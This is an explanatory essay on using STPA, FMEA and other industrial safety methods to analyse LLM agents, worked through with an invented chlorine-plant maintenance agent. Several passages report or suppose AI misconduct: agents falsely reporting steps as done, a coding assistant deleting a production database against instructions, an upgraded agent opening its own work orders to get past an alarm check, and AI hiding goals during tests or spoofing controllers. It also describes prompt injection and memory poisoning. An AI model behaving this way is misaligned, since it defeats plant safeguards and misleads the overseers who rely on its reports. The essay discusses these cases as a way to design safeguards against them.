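# Applying industrial safety and quality methods to the design of AI agents

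## Industrial safety and quality methods, and what is different about AI agents

Industrial safety and quality methods are the procedures that chemical plants, aircraft makers and drug factories use to find hazards, review designs, control changes and learn from failures. Engineers now apply some of them to AI agents, in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) plans steps and acts through software tools in a loop. An agent can query a database, send an email or file a work order without a person typing the command, so its errors can do more than give someone a wrong answer. Safety departments have started to use agents too. In *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) describes agents that link incident reports, inspections and change requests, and advises companies to treat adding such an agent as a change to the plant that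 needs its own hazard assessment.

### Loss, hazard, risk and safeguard

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders refuse to accept. For a plant that stores liquid chlorine near a town, the obvious loss is damage to townspeople's lungs. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one kind of hazard analysis, also counts leaked information and lost reputation as losses, which makes the idea usable for software.

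A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Chlorine outside its tank is a hazard even when the wind carries it out to sea, because engineers can control the tank but not the wind. Leveson and Thomas insist on listing causes, such as a corroded weld, separately from hazards, because an analyst who starts from broken parts will overlook releases that happen when nothing is broken.

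Risk combines how often something happens with how bad it is. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* gives the simple form as frequency multiplied by consequence. If the tank leaked once in 200 years and a leak killed four people on average (both figures are illustrative), the risk would be 0.02 deaths a year. A smaller leak every 50 years that killed one person would give the same number, but a plant manager could reasonably treat the two differently.

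A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard or limits its harm. AIChE includes human actions as well as devices. At the chlorine tank, a relief system that vents into a scrubber and a gas alarm that sends people indoors are both safeguards. The alarm works only if it is switched on and somebody responds to it.

### Where the methods come from

System safety grew out of system theory, which engineers developed after the Second World War for projects too complex to understand piece by piece. Leveson and Thomas place the theory's first engineering uses in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Process safety is the chemical industry's branch of system safety. In the 1960s, engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies guide words such as "more" or "other than" to each step of a process. The explosion at Flixborough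 in 1974 and the gas release at Bhopal in 1984, which killed thousands, pushed governments to require hazard studies by law.

Quality management began as an effort to control variation in manufactured goods. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on telephone equipment, drew the first control chart. It plots a measurement over time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real shift. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, began teaching such methods to Japanese managers and engineers in 1950. Toyota combined statistical control with its own rule that any worker who saw a defect could stop the production line.

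Operational excellence is a later name for the daily practices that Toyota made famous. It combines standard work, in which everyone does a task the best way known until someone shows a better one, with continuous improvement, the habit of looking for better ways. Its advocates say that safe plants are also productive plants. Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa, described safety and productivity as "glued together", in a passage that InformIT reproduces from a process safety textbook. This is one executive's account of one company, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

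### How an AI agent works

Suppose the chlorine plant gives its maintenance department an agent that reads sensor data and equipment manuals, writes work orders, and can ask to suppress an alarm for up to two hours. It handles 10,000 tasks a year, or about 27 a day. The agent and its numbers are invented, but similar research systems exist. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) presents an agent for chillers that works from sensor data, alerts and work orders. Most of the invented agent's duties are advisory, which fits the judgement in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) that language models in control rooms currently work best as backup assistants. Alarm suppression goes beyond advice, but plants want it because, as *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes, many alarms in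 quick succession can overwhelm operators, and a faulty detector that sounds every minute can make them miss a more important alarm.

The agent has four parts, connected by an ordinary control program. The model comes from an outside supplier. The instructions are a document that the plant's engineers wrote in ordinary English. The tools are programs outside the model, here the sensor database, the manual search, the work-order system and the alarm system. Each request to a tool is a tool call. The memory holds notes that the agent keeps from one task to the next. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole system as the thing to engineer, because the behaviour comes from the model and its surrounding code together.

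Suppose a gas detector reports a fault. The control program combines the instructions, the stored notes and the fault report into a single text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call for the last day's readings. The program fetches them, adds them to the text and sends everything back. The readings show a flat line, and the model calls for the manual, which lists a recalibration time of 90 minutes. The model then makes two more tool calls, to write a work order and to request two hours of alarm suppression, and the task ends. The program adds each result to the text for the next step, so if the model misreads the manual at step two, the error is still in the text at step five.

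### What strains the old methods

An agent might respond to the same detector fault with a different series of tool calls on another day. Most safety-critical fields would count that as a defect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that flight software and reactor protection must respond the same way every time. They measured consistency by running each task repeatedly and scoring it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores 1 because it is fully consistent, and engineers can plan around a tool they know does not work. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability by early 2026. Stronger models have come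 out since, but a better average is still little guide to how much an agent's results vary between runs.

AI agents also differ in how their behavior is specified. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts classical control software, which has explicit states and checkable logic, with an agent whose course of action emerges as the model generates text. Suppose the plant's instructions allow suppression "only while the instrument is under repair", without saying whether that covers an instrument still waiting for its technician. A programmer would have had to decide before writing the code, but someone writing instructions can miss the gap, leaving the model to fill it afresh on every task. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that errors are harder to predict without explicit specifications. An agent may also violate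 a clear instruction. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

A supplier can change a model remotely overnight, whereas a pump stays the same until somebody replaces it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an older study of ChatGPT that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions only months apart. Many parts of the system besides the model's weights can also drift, including filters, document search and the routing of requests.

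Memory can change an agent's behaviour after reviewers have approved it, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a technician mentions that detector 4 gives false alarms in wet weather, and the agent stores the remark. A year later the plant replaces the detector, but the outdated remark stays in the agent's notes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, class stale memory as a failure of the operating loop, which can occur even when each output looks plausible on its own.

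An AI agent, unlike a mechanical relief valve, can also be redirected by text from outside. The model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a supplier's manual can work as a command. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers steered an agent's later actions by poisoning the documents it retrieves or by planting false memories through ordinary queries.

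An AI agent may hide its own errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. It uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases where an internal error leaked into the model's text and the system turned it into false output that was coherent and fit the context. Operators know how to respond to an error code, but a confident false statement that a detector is healthy gives them no sign of a problem. Eight weeks of incidents in one system cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere.

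### The case for transfer

People, like AI agents, behave inconsistently, work from loosely worded instructions, misremember and fall for tricks, yet industry has run dangerous plants with them for well over a century. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* and apply a distinction from the study of human error. The person approach traces an accident to an individual and responds with training or discipline; for an agent, the equivalent is retraining the model. The system approach assumes that some errors will always happen and redesigns the surroundings so that fewer occur and the rest do less damage. Bellay and colleagues think the connection between agent and system deserves as much attention as retraining.

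To show that the experience carries over, they match each item in the "dirty dozen", a standard list of twelve causes of human error, with a weakness in agents. Fatigue corresponds to a task with more text than the model can handle, so that it loses track of earlier safety instructions. Pressure corresponds to false reporting, where an agent that has carried out only the first and last of five steps may report all five as done. They also describe a weakness that follows from the loop, in which an agent may reject a forbidden action at first, rephrase it several times, and eventually accept its own rewording.

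Their remedies are mostly outside the model. Designers can give data-heavy subtasks to separate agents to keep the main agent's context short. They can require the agent to work out the combined effect of a plan, since steps that look harmless may add up to a forbidden act. They can also restrict the language the agent uses for requests so that an ordinary program can check them. For instance, the plant's alarm tool might accept only an alarm number, a duration and an open work order.

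The argument is good, but it comes from a five-page position paper without experiments, and some of the matches are loose. For example, Bellay and colleagues match lack of assertiveness with irrelevant output in one place and with diluted attention in another. They also concede that the inner workings of agents are often less stable than those of people. Another difference is that copies of one model share the same bad habits, while technicians' bad habits vary from person to person.

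Safety science gives a deeper reason to look beyond individual parts. Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property because it arises from how parts interact. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the leg sensors gave a brief false signal, which was normal for such sensors. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, and the requirements did not cover the signal. Pan and colleagues describe a case closer to the maintenance agent, in which an assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) conclude that good benchmark scores, which describe a component, cannot establish that a deployed system is safe.

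That shows sound parts can make an unsafe system. The argument for transferring these methods to AI agents depends on the reverse, that a safe system can contain an unsound part, which needs separate evidence. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) provide some in *OperAItor*. They simulated a chemical plant with 11 automatic protective functions that the agents could not bypass, and ran it through 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With a small, weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, in charge of recovery, it stopped in 13. When fixed rules checked each of the model's proposed actions against the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating limits, it stopped in 7, about as few as with stronger models that had their own checks. When a second language model acted as judge, the plant stopped in 15, more than with the small model alone.

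So better surroundings made up for a poor component, at least in simulation. The simulated clock stopped while the agents deliberated, but a real plant would keep running. The score also counted plant stops, which usually mean that the protective system is working as intended. Vyas and Mercangöz measured how much production was saved while the agents had no access to the protective system. The maintenance agent does not have that separation, because a request to suppress a gas alarm directly affects a safeguard.

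### The main doubt

Much industrial safety practice assumes that a system's parts fail in known, stable ways. The analyst divides the system into parts, estimates how often each one fails and combines the estimates. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part or step can fail and ranks the failures, takes a similar approach. According to Leveson and Thomas, the calculation is valid only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole system, and do not affect each other through feedback. Even in systems without AI, the results could be badly wrong. One maker of aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations for multiplying together low probabilities that someone, often the manufacturer, has merely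 asserted.

Zhao sets out what an honest figure requires. For conventional safety software, the probability of dangerous failure on demand is

PFD = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*),

where P(*x*) is the share of real demands that are of type *x*, and F(*x*) is 1 if the software fails dangerously on *x* and 0 if it does not. Testers draw demands from real use, reset the system between trials and count the failures. With an agent, F(*x*) is no longer a plain 0 or 1, because the same demand can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Memory ties one trial to the next, whoever judges the results may be wrong, and the supplier may change the model halfway through. Zhao believes that the old concepts survive and the modelling gets much harder, and offers a research agenda rather than a finished method.

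Suppose, again for illustration, that the maintenance agent completes a year's 10,000 tasks without a dangerous action, and that the tasks are independent trials under fixed conditions. We could then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about three dangerous actions the next year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one dangerous action in ten years would take about 300,000 tasks without one, or thirty years of work by an unchanged agent. Simulated tasks would be faster, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation resembles the plant.

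This doubt therefore applies most to methods that need a failure rate for the model. It applies much less to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, because engineers can use it to find commands that would be dangerous in a given state without knowing how often the model will issue them. Pan and colleagues think that most of the classical methods still apply if engineers reinterpret their terms: a "repair" may be retraining or a tighter permission, exposure may be measured in tool calls instead of hours, and test evidence expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. For the chlorine plant, that is a reason to decide first which alarms no request may silence, and to use failure-rate calculations for parts that don't change, such as the timer that switches an alarm back on after two hours.

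## Finding hazards in the agent's control loops

The chlorine plant's engineers have to work out when silencing an alarm would be dangerous before they can decide which alarms no request may silence. STPA is a procedure for working this out. It treats an accident as a loss of control: a person or a program gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances, or fails to give a necessary one, often because of a false picture of the process. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps: naming the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, finding the unsafe control actions, and writing the scenarios that could cause those actions. Analysts often return to an earlier step because of something they discover in a later one.

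The method fits AI agents well because a tool call is already a command, with a sender, a recipient and a time. The maintenance agent's most dangerous command is "suppress alarm", so the example applies all four steps to it. A full analysis would do the same for every command in the system.

### Naming losses and hazards

Analysts begin by listing the stakeholders and asking what each values. Technicians and townspeople value their health, so the first loss (L-1) is injury from chlorine. The owner values output, so the second (L-2) is lost production.

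Besides leading to a loss under unfavourable conditions, a hazard must be a state of the whole system and one that the engineers never want. "Chlorine in the tank" does not qualify, because storing chlorine is what the tank is for. "Detector 4 is broken" does not qualify either, because it describes a single component. Two hazards matter for the alarm command:

- H-1: People are within reach of a possible chlorine leak and nothing would warn them [L-1].
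- H-2: Operators receive more false alarms than they can check [L-1, L-2].

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, and leaving out the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem.

Analysts can invert a hazard to get a constraint on the system. For H-1, something must be able to warn people wherever a leak could reach them. Analysts can also add constraints for when the hazard has already occurred. For example, if an area loses its warning, people must leave it or someone must watch for gas. Neither constraint specifies a device, because choosing one this early could lead analysts to overlook a better solution.

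### Drawing the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of who can command what. Controllers are drawn above the things they control, with commands running down and feedback running up. At the chlorine plant, the manager is at the top, sets the rules for suppression and can switch the agent off. Below the manager, the technician accepts or rejects the agent's work orders and can cancel a suppression. The agent sends "suppress alarm", with an alarm number and a duration, to the alarm system, which silences the horn. For feedback, the alarm system returns its status to the agent, the agent writes a log for the technician, and the technician reports to the manager.

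An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. The agent may ignore the manager's rules, and the technician may never read the log. Later steps deal with those possibilities.

Each controller has a control algorithm for choosing commands and a process model that represents the thing it controls. In a person, the control algorithm consists of habits and procedures, and the process model is a mental picture. Much of the maintenance agent's process model is in the text that the control program assembles from instructions, notes and readings. Engineers can read that text, unlike a technician's mental picture, but it is an incomplete record of the process model because the language model may misread it or fill gaps from its training.

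Analysts can derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skidding. The maintenance agent should end a suppression when the repair is over, so it needs confirmation that the technician has closed the work order and that the detector has passed its test. In the task described earlier, it could receive neither confirmation because the task ended as soon as the agent had requested the suppression.

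Gaps like this are common in ordinary software. In an account of its STPA training, Google reports that most developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback path. Just drawing the diagram often reveals the omission.

Placing an AI system in the diagram can be harder than placing a brake controller. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially, the program only advises, but if a hospital requires doctors to use it, it constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. Similarly, if the plant manager requires technicians to carry out every work order the agent writes, the diagram needs a command arrow from the agent to the technician.

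### Finding unsafe control actions

A hazard can result when a controller withholds a command, gives it, mistimes it, or lets it run for the wrong length of time. Analysts check each command for these four types of unsafe control action and turn each one they find into a constraint on the controller. The table does this for "suppress alarm", using illustrative time limits.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
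|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not request suppression while a faulty detector sounds every minute [H-2]. | The agent must request suppression or call the control room within five minutes of diagnosing the fault. |
| Given | The agent suppresses the only working alarm in an area where people are present [H-1]. | The agent must not suppress an alarm unless another detector, or a person with a portable one, covers the area. |
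| Mistimed | The agent suppresses the alarm before the technician has reached the detector [H-1]. | The agent must not suppress an alarm until the technician has checked in at the detector. |
| Stopped too soon | The agent lets the suppression run out while the technician is still applying test gas [H-2]. | The agent must ask the technician, before the time runs out, whether to renew the suppression. |
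| Stopped too late | The agent lets the suppression continue after the detector has passed its test [H-1]. | The agent must end the suppression when the detector passes its test, and after two hours unless the technician renews it. |

Every entry in the middle column includes a controller, a command, a context and a hazard. The context matters most, because suppressing an alarm is dangerous only in some contexts. Beginners often replace the context with an outcome ("the agent suppresses the alarm and somebody is hurt") or a belief ("the agent suppresses the alarm because it thinks the detector is faulty"). With only an outcome, engineers have no condition to check for, and beliefs are analyzed in the next step. For commands that contain numbers, analysts also ask what happens if a number is too high, too low or otherwise wrong, as when the agent silences alarm 14 instead of alarm 4.

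Going through the types settles questions that the agent's English instructions left open. The instructions allowed suppression "only while the instrument is under repair" but didn't define when a repair begins, which the timing constraint now does. The last row shows an error in the earlier task, where the agent asked to suppress the alarm for two hours although the manual gave a repair time of 90 minutes. If the repair had taken 90 minutes, the alarm would have stayed off for half an hour after the detector was working again.

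The exercise can also show where constraints conflict. Suppose the detector that sounds every minute is the only one in its area. Without the words "or call the control room", the first constraint would require the agent to silence the detector and the second would forbid it. If the engineers don't resolve that conflict in advance, a language model might resolve it differently each time.

The last row is necessary even though the plant already has a timer that ends every suppression after two hours. Leveson and Thomas reject leaving out a hazard because a safeguard exists, since STPA is a worst-case analysis and in the worst case the timer does not work. They also state that the four types are provably complete, but that proof covers only the types, and analysts can still miss a context.

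### Writing the loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why an unsafe control action would happen. The controller may have broken down, its way of choosing commands may be flawed, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong. A process model can go wrong because feedback was false, late or missing, or because the controller misread correct feedback.

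In the second row of the table, the agent suppresses the only working alarm in an occupied area. In one scenario, detector 4 shows a flat line and the agent concludes that it has failed. But a detector may also show a flat line, at the top of its scale, when there is more gas than it can measure. The feedback was accurate, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. This scenario leads to a new requirement that the alarm tool must block any attempt to silence a detector that reads at the top of its range.

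In another scenario, the agent cannot know that two contractors are working beside the tank, because none of its tools reports where people are. The engineers would have to connect the agent to the plant's entry records or leave the decision to someone who can see the area, since better instructions would not supply the missing information.

Leveson and Thomas want analysts to trace the causes of a failure until they can explain why the feedback was wrong. In their aircraft example, the brakes do not engage because the controller still registers the aircraft as airborne. It never received the touchdown signal, perhaps because the wheels were sliding on a wet runway. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could forge, alter or block that signal. For the maintenance agent, this question covers a command planted in a supplier's manual.

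Other scenarios begin with a correct command that never takes effect. The agent may tell the alarm system to end a suppression and record in its text that the alarm is restored, even though the connection failed. Assuming that earlier commands succeeded is a common flaw in software. In Google's 2025 podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, a reliability engineer at the company, describes finding this flaw in the design of a program for Google Maps. The program was to compare each new file of road closures with the previous file and add any differences to the map. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference, and the closure would never appear. Google Maps could then direct drivers across a parade. Klein and the developers found about three gaps of this kind in an hour and a half of STPA, before anyone had written the code.

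Google's main published example concerns feedback. In an article published by USENIX, an association for computer systems professionals, the company describes a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The engineers had taken great care over how the program calculated new quotas, but less over the data on current use. In 2021 the program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and calculated a quota to match. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but the engineers had forgotten to include any feedback telling people it was pending. Nobody objected, and the reduction caused a significant outage. The case illustrates the method well, but because the analysis was presented after the outage, it cannot show that STPA would have prevented it.

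### From requirements to enforced rules

A written constraint does not stop a tool call by itself. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA to derive rules that a program could enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works.

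The analysis starts from what people value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news, so the losses are a leak of private information and a late notice. These losses lead to two requirements, stated in English. The agent must leave private information out of notices unless the user has authorised sharing it, and it must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

A language model can follow or ignore such sentences, and no program can check them as they stand. Doshi and colleagues therefore restate them in terms of data and tools. The first becomes a rule on data flow: the details of an event are private to the people attending it, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not entitled to see. The second becomes a rule on order: after every change to an event, the agent must directly send one email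 to each attendee. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules in four tiers:

- Block: the program refuses any email that would carry private data to the wrong person.
- Require: each change to an event must lead to one email per attendee.
- Allow: the first notice to each attendee goes out without the user's approval.
- Confirm: the user decides whether an email may include private information.

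Keeping the last tier small is important, because people who receive constant requests for approval stop reading them.

The program can apply these rules only if the data are labeled. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool would have to declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output has been verified. If a tool marks an item as possibly personal, the program can ask the user. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

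To check the rules, the team described the system in Alloy, a language for modelling software in logic. The description includes the tools, the labelled messages and a formula that is true whenever private data reach a tool that should not have them. Alloy searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent move a meeting and notify the attendees.

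This demonstrates feasibility on one small example. Alloy searched a logical description rather than a running agent, and the program that would intercept real tool calls was still a plan when the paper appeared. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since an appointment wrongly marked as public would pass every check.

The rules themselves would benefit from a full fourth step. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so this block would stop it from sending the notices that the second rule requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which avoids this problem. The second rule has a gap too, because it takes effect when the agent calls the calendar tool, even if the calendar fails to save the change.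 The rule would then make the agent announce a new time that is not on the calendar.

The same tiers suit the chlorine plant. A program could block the agent from suppressing alarms on a protected list, require a message to the control room after every suppression, let the agent read sensors and manuals freely, and have a technician confirm the suppression of any alarm not on the list.

### What machine learning adds

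STPA comes from industries whose machines do not usually acquire new abilities. To see what has to change for AI, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis program, an insulin pump controlled by software that learns by trial and error, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. From these cases they developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

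Most of the method carried over, and the search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. PHASE expands the list of losses to include harms such as reduced privacy or, for the artists, reduced creativity. It also defines the system as the work of developing and using a model instead of the model itself. Developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them.

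The addition most relevant to agents is a class of scenarios in which capabilities outgrow the safeguards through retraining, an update or a wider range of uses. Suppose the alarm tool at the chlorine plant accepts a suppression request only if it cites an open work order, but the agent can also write work orders. For a year, the agent never uses this ability to get around the check. Then the supplier releases a more capable model, and the agent starts opening an order whenever it needs one to silence a noisy alarm, so the unchanged check no longer works as a safeguard. The engineers can prevent this before the upgrade by requiring a work order that a technician has accepted.

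Leveson and Thomas already list control algorithms that become inadequate as conditions change, so Rismani and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this class of scenarios unique to AI. PHASE adds a useful reminder that an improvement can defeat a safeguard as easily as decay can. The evidence for the guideline is limited. One researcher carried out all three analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts. None of the systems was a language-model agent, and the study did not compare PHASE with ordinary STPA.

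The agent is the controller in the alarm loop, and people try to control the agent through another loop above it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) classifies the causes of failure in that upper loop by the part of the loop where they arise. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.)

Some causes lie in how the people in charge choose their commands. Their rules may be missing or out of date, or they may relax good rules after a period when only luck prevented incidents. They may be much slower than the AI system, or depend on it so heavily that they are unwilling to switch it off. Other causes lie in what those people believe. They may misjudge what the system can do, overlook a change in its working conditions, or take good behaviour in tests as proof of good goals when the system has recognised the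 test and is hiding different goals.

The AI system may also fail to carry out a command because it ranks its goals differently from how its designers would, pursues goals of its own, or correctly recognises that obeying would create a hazard. Finally, the channels between people and the system can fail. Commands and feedback can arrive late or garbled, and a system with its own goals might manipulate the login procedure so that a genuine controller looks like an impostor.

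Barrett and colleagues arrange these causes in tables that analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step. The entry on dependence is useful for the chlorine plant. After the agent has handled 10,000 tasks, the plant may no longer employ enough people to diagnose faults by hand, so a manager who sees a dangerous suppression may hesitate to turn the agent off. One resulting constraint is that the plant must keep enough staff who can diagnose faults without the agent.

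The team tested the tables only lightly, on an imagined agent that monitors chats for bomb threats, and found that many of the entries applied. The classification covers only systems already in operation, with a human controller in charge of a process that contains AI. It excludes systems that modify their own training and groups of interacting agents. The team also acknowledges that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

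### Starting early and limiting the work

Leveson and Thomas consider STPA most efficient when designers have not yet made their main decisions. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried this kind of early analysis on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The chatbot had almost no safeguards beyond its instructions and those built into ChatGPT, and they aimed to use the hazards to design some. Hong and Kästner also worked on the calendar agent, so the two papers are not independent support for the approach.

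The team listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, using a language model to generate most of the suggestions, and then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions, a harm the team says it would not otherwise have anticipated. The team then designed safeguards for three of the hazards. Its first design for monitoring gave the operators a dashboard, but when the team went through the unsafe control actions, it found that nobody was responsible for checking the dashboard. It added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alerts, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

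That is a real improvement for an afternoon's thought about a hiking app, but even after merging, the list is at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some of its entries are also not hazards by their definition. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing solution, so an analyst who starts from it has already decided what to build. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They did not follow a released product to see which harms occurred, so the exercise shows that early analysis can produce plausible warnings, but not how many of them were useful.

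Google has the best available figures on the effort STPA takes for large systems. Its USENIX article reports that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks, and that analyses found hundreds of scenarios across some of the company's most complex systems, which engineers could deal with before they led to an outage. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a much smaller analysis, of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to about 50 hours of work in total. The presentation describes the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

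The company is describing its own work, and the article gives no count of outages prevented and no comparison with an ordinary design review of the same systems. Leveson and Thomas go further, stating that in many comparisons STPA found everything that older methods such as FMEA and HAZOP found, and more, at lower cost. Leveson created STPA, so such a sweeping result needs independent confirmation.

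The analyst's skill also affects how much effort the analysis takes. Google found it hard to teach engineers in a two-day workshop how much detail a control structure should contain. For the maintenance agent, an arrow labelled "sends commands" would be too vague to analyse, while a separate arrow for every database query would make the alarm command hard to find among hundreds of harmless ones.

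Google has also relaxed the method. Google engineer Jeffrey Snover says in the company's podcast that the original version expects designers to solve every scenario, which suits a nuclear plant but not commercial software. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and how much prevention would cost. It doesn't rank them by probability, because a reliable estimate needs a great many samples. A team that maintains road maps can reasonably leave a scenario unsolved if preventing it would be expensive. A plant with a tank of chlorine beside a town is more like a nuclear plant, at least for the commands that affect its alarms.

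### Agents with a wide scope

The maintenance agent's job is narrow enough that we can say when each of its commands is dangerous. Many companies want an agent that can do whatever an employee asks. Doshi and colleagues concede that precise safety requirements are hard to write for such an agent, and they limit their proposal to agents with specific tasks. If they are right about general-purpose agents, STPA is of little use for some of the most ambitious systems.

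Analysing one particular use is part of the answer. Rismani and colleagues did this for image generators, which people can use for almost anything. They drew the boundary of their analysis around making and publishing a storyboard, because "use of the demo" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control. Within the narrower boundary, people could control the spread of harmful images through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. A company that deploys a general agent can likewise analyse what the agent will do in the maintenance department, even if nobody can analyse everything it might do elsewhere.

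Attaching constraints to commands rather than tasks also helps. Employees may give an agent countless different tasks, but any task that involves the alarm system goes through the same tool, and silencing the only working alarm in an occupied area is dangerous whatever the reason.

This works as long as each tool does one recognisable thing. It fails when an agent can write and run any program, because a single tool call could delete a file, send a message or change an alarm setting. The engineers would have to replace that tool with narrower ones, or run it where it cannot access anything important. Both options reduce the generality that made the agent attractive.

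Even that may not be enough for some systems. Barrett and colleagues point out that trying to draw the control structure can still be useful if it shows designers that nothing would control their planned system, which gives them a reason not to build it. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues think that agents in safety-critical work should perhaps have very little autonomy or not be used at all.

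## Listing failure modes and deviations step by step

STPA works down from losses to the commands that could cause them, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the failure of a single part or step to the people it would affect. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide for AI developers from Australia's national science agency, traces the method to a 1949 US military procedure and credits Ford with bringing it into the car industry in the 1970s.

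HAZOP also goes step by step, but engineers use its guide words to look for any result that differs from what the designers intended, even if nothing has failed. Both methods examine parts of the maintenance agent that the STPA example hardly covered, such as the manual search and the sensor database.

### Building the table

An FMEA of a machine lists its parts, and an FMEA of a process lists its steps. When a detector reports a fault, the maintenance agent goes through about six steps: it reads the report, fetches recent readings, looks up the manual, recalls stored notes, writes a work order and requests suppression of the alarm. For each step, the team fills in five columns:

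- Failure mode: what goes wrong at this step, such as a tool call that names the wrong alarm.
- Effect: what follows from it, up to the worst consequence for people.
- Cause: why the step goes wrong.
- Existing detection: whatever would already reveal the failure before it did harm.
- Action: what the team will change, with a person responsible and a date.

*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023) presents a seven-step version of the method for German carmakers and their suppliers. The team plans the work, maps the structure and writes down what each part is for, then turns to failures in the fourth step. This preparation takes some care with an agent. "Look up the manual" could mean finding any manual for the detector or finding the current one, so using an old edition counts as a failure only if the team has written "current".

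The same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part the team is analysing. Suppose the model misreads a 4 as a 14, the tool call names alarm 14, and alarm 14 goes silent. For the plant's engineers, the misreading is the cause and the wrong tool call is the failure mode, but for the company that supplies the model, the misreading is the failure mode. A team that does not settle which part it is analysing at the start may enter one problem in three rows.

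### The risk priority number and its flaw

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so teams need some way to decide what to fix first. The traditional way is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The team scores each factor from 1 to 10. A severity of 10 might mean that the failure could endanger someone without warning, and a severity of 1 that nobody would notice it. A high occurrence score means the cause arises often. The detection scale is reversed, so a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a number from 1 to 1,000, then addresses the failures in order from the highest number until time or money runs out.

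Suppose one failure silences the only working alarm beside the chlorine tank. It is rare and the existing checks usually catch it, so the team scores it 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Another failure puts work orders under the wrong cost code and is scored 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. (These scores are illustrative.) If the team ranked the failures by RPN, it would fix the cost codes before the alarm.

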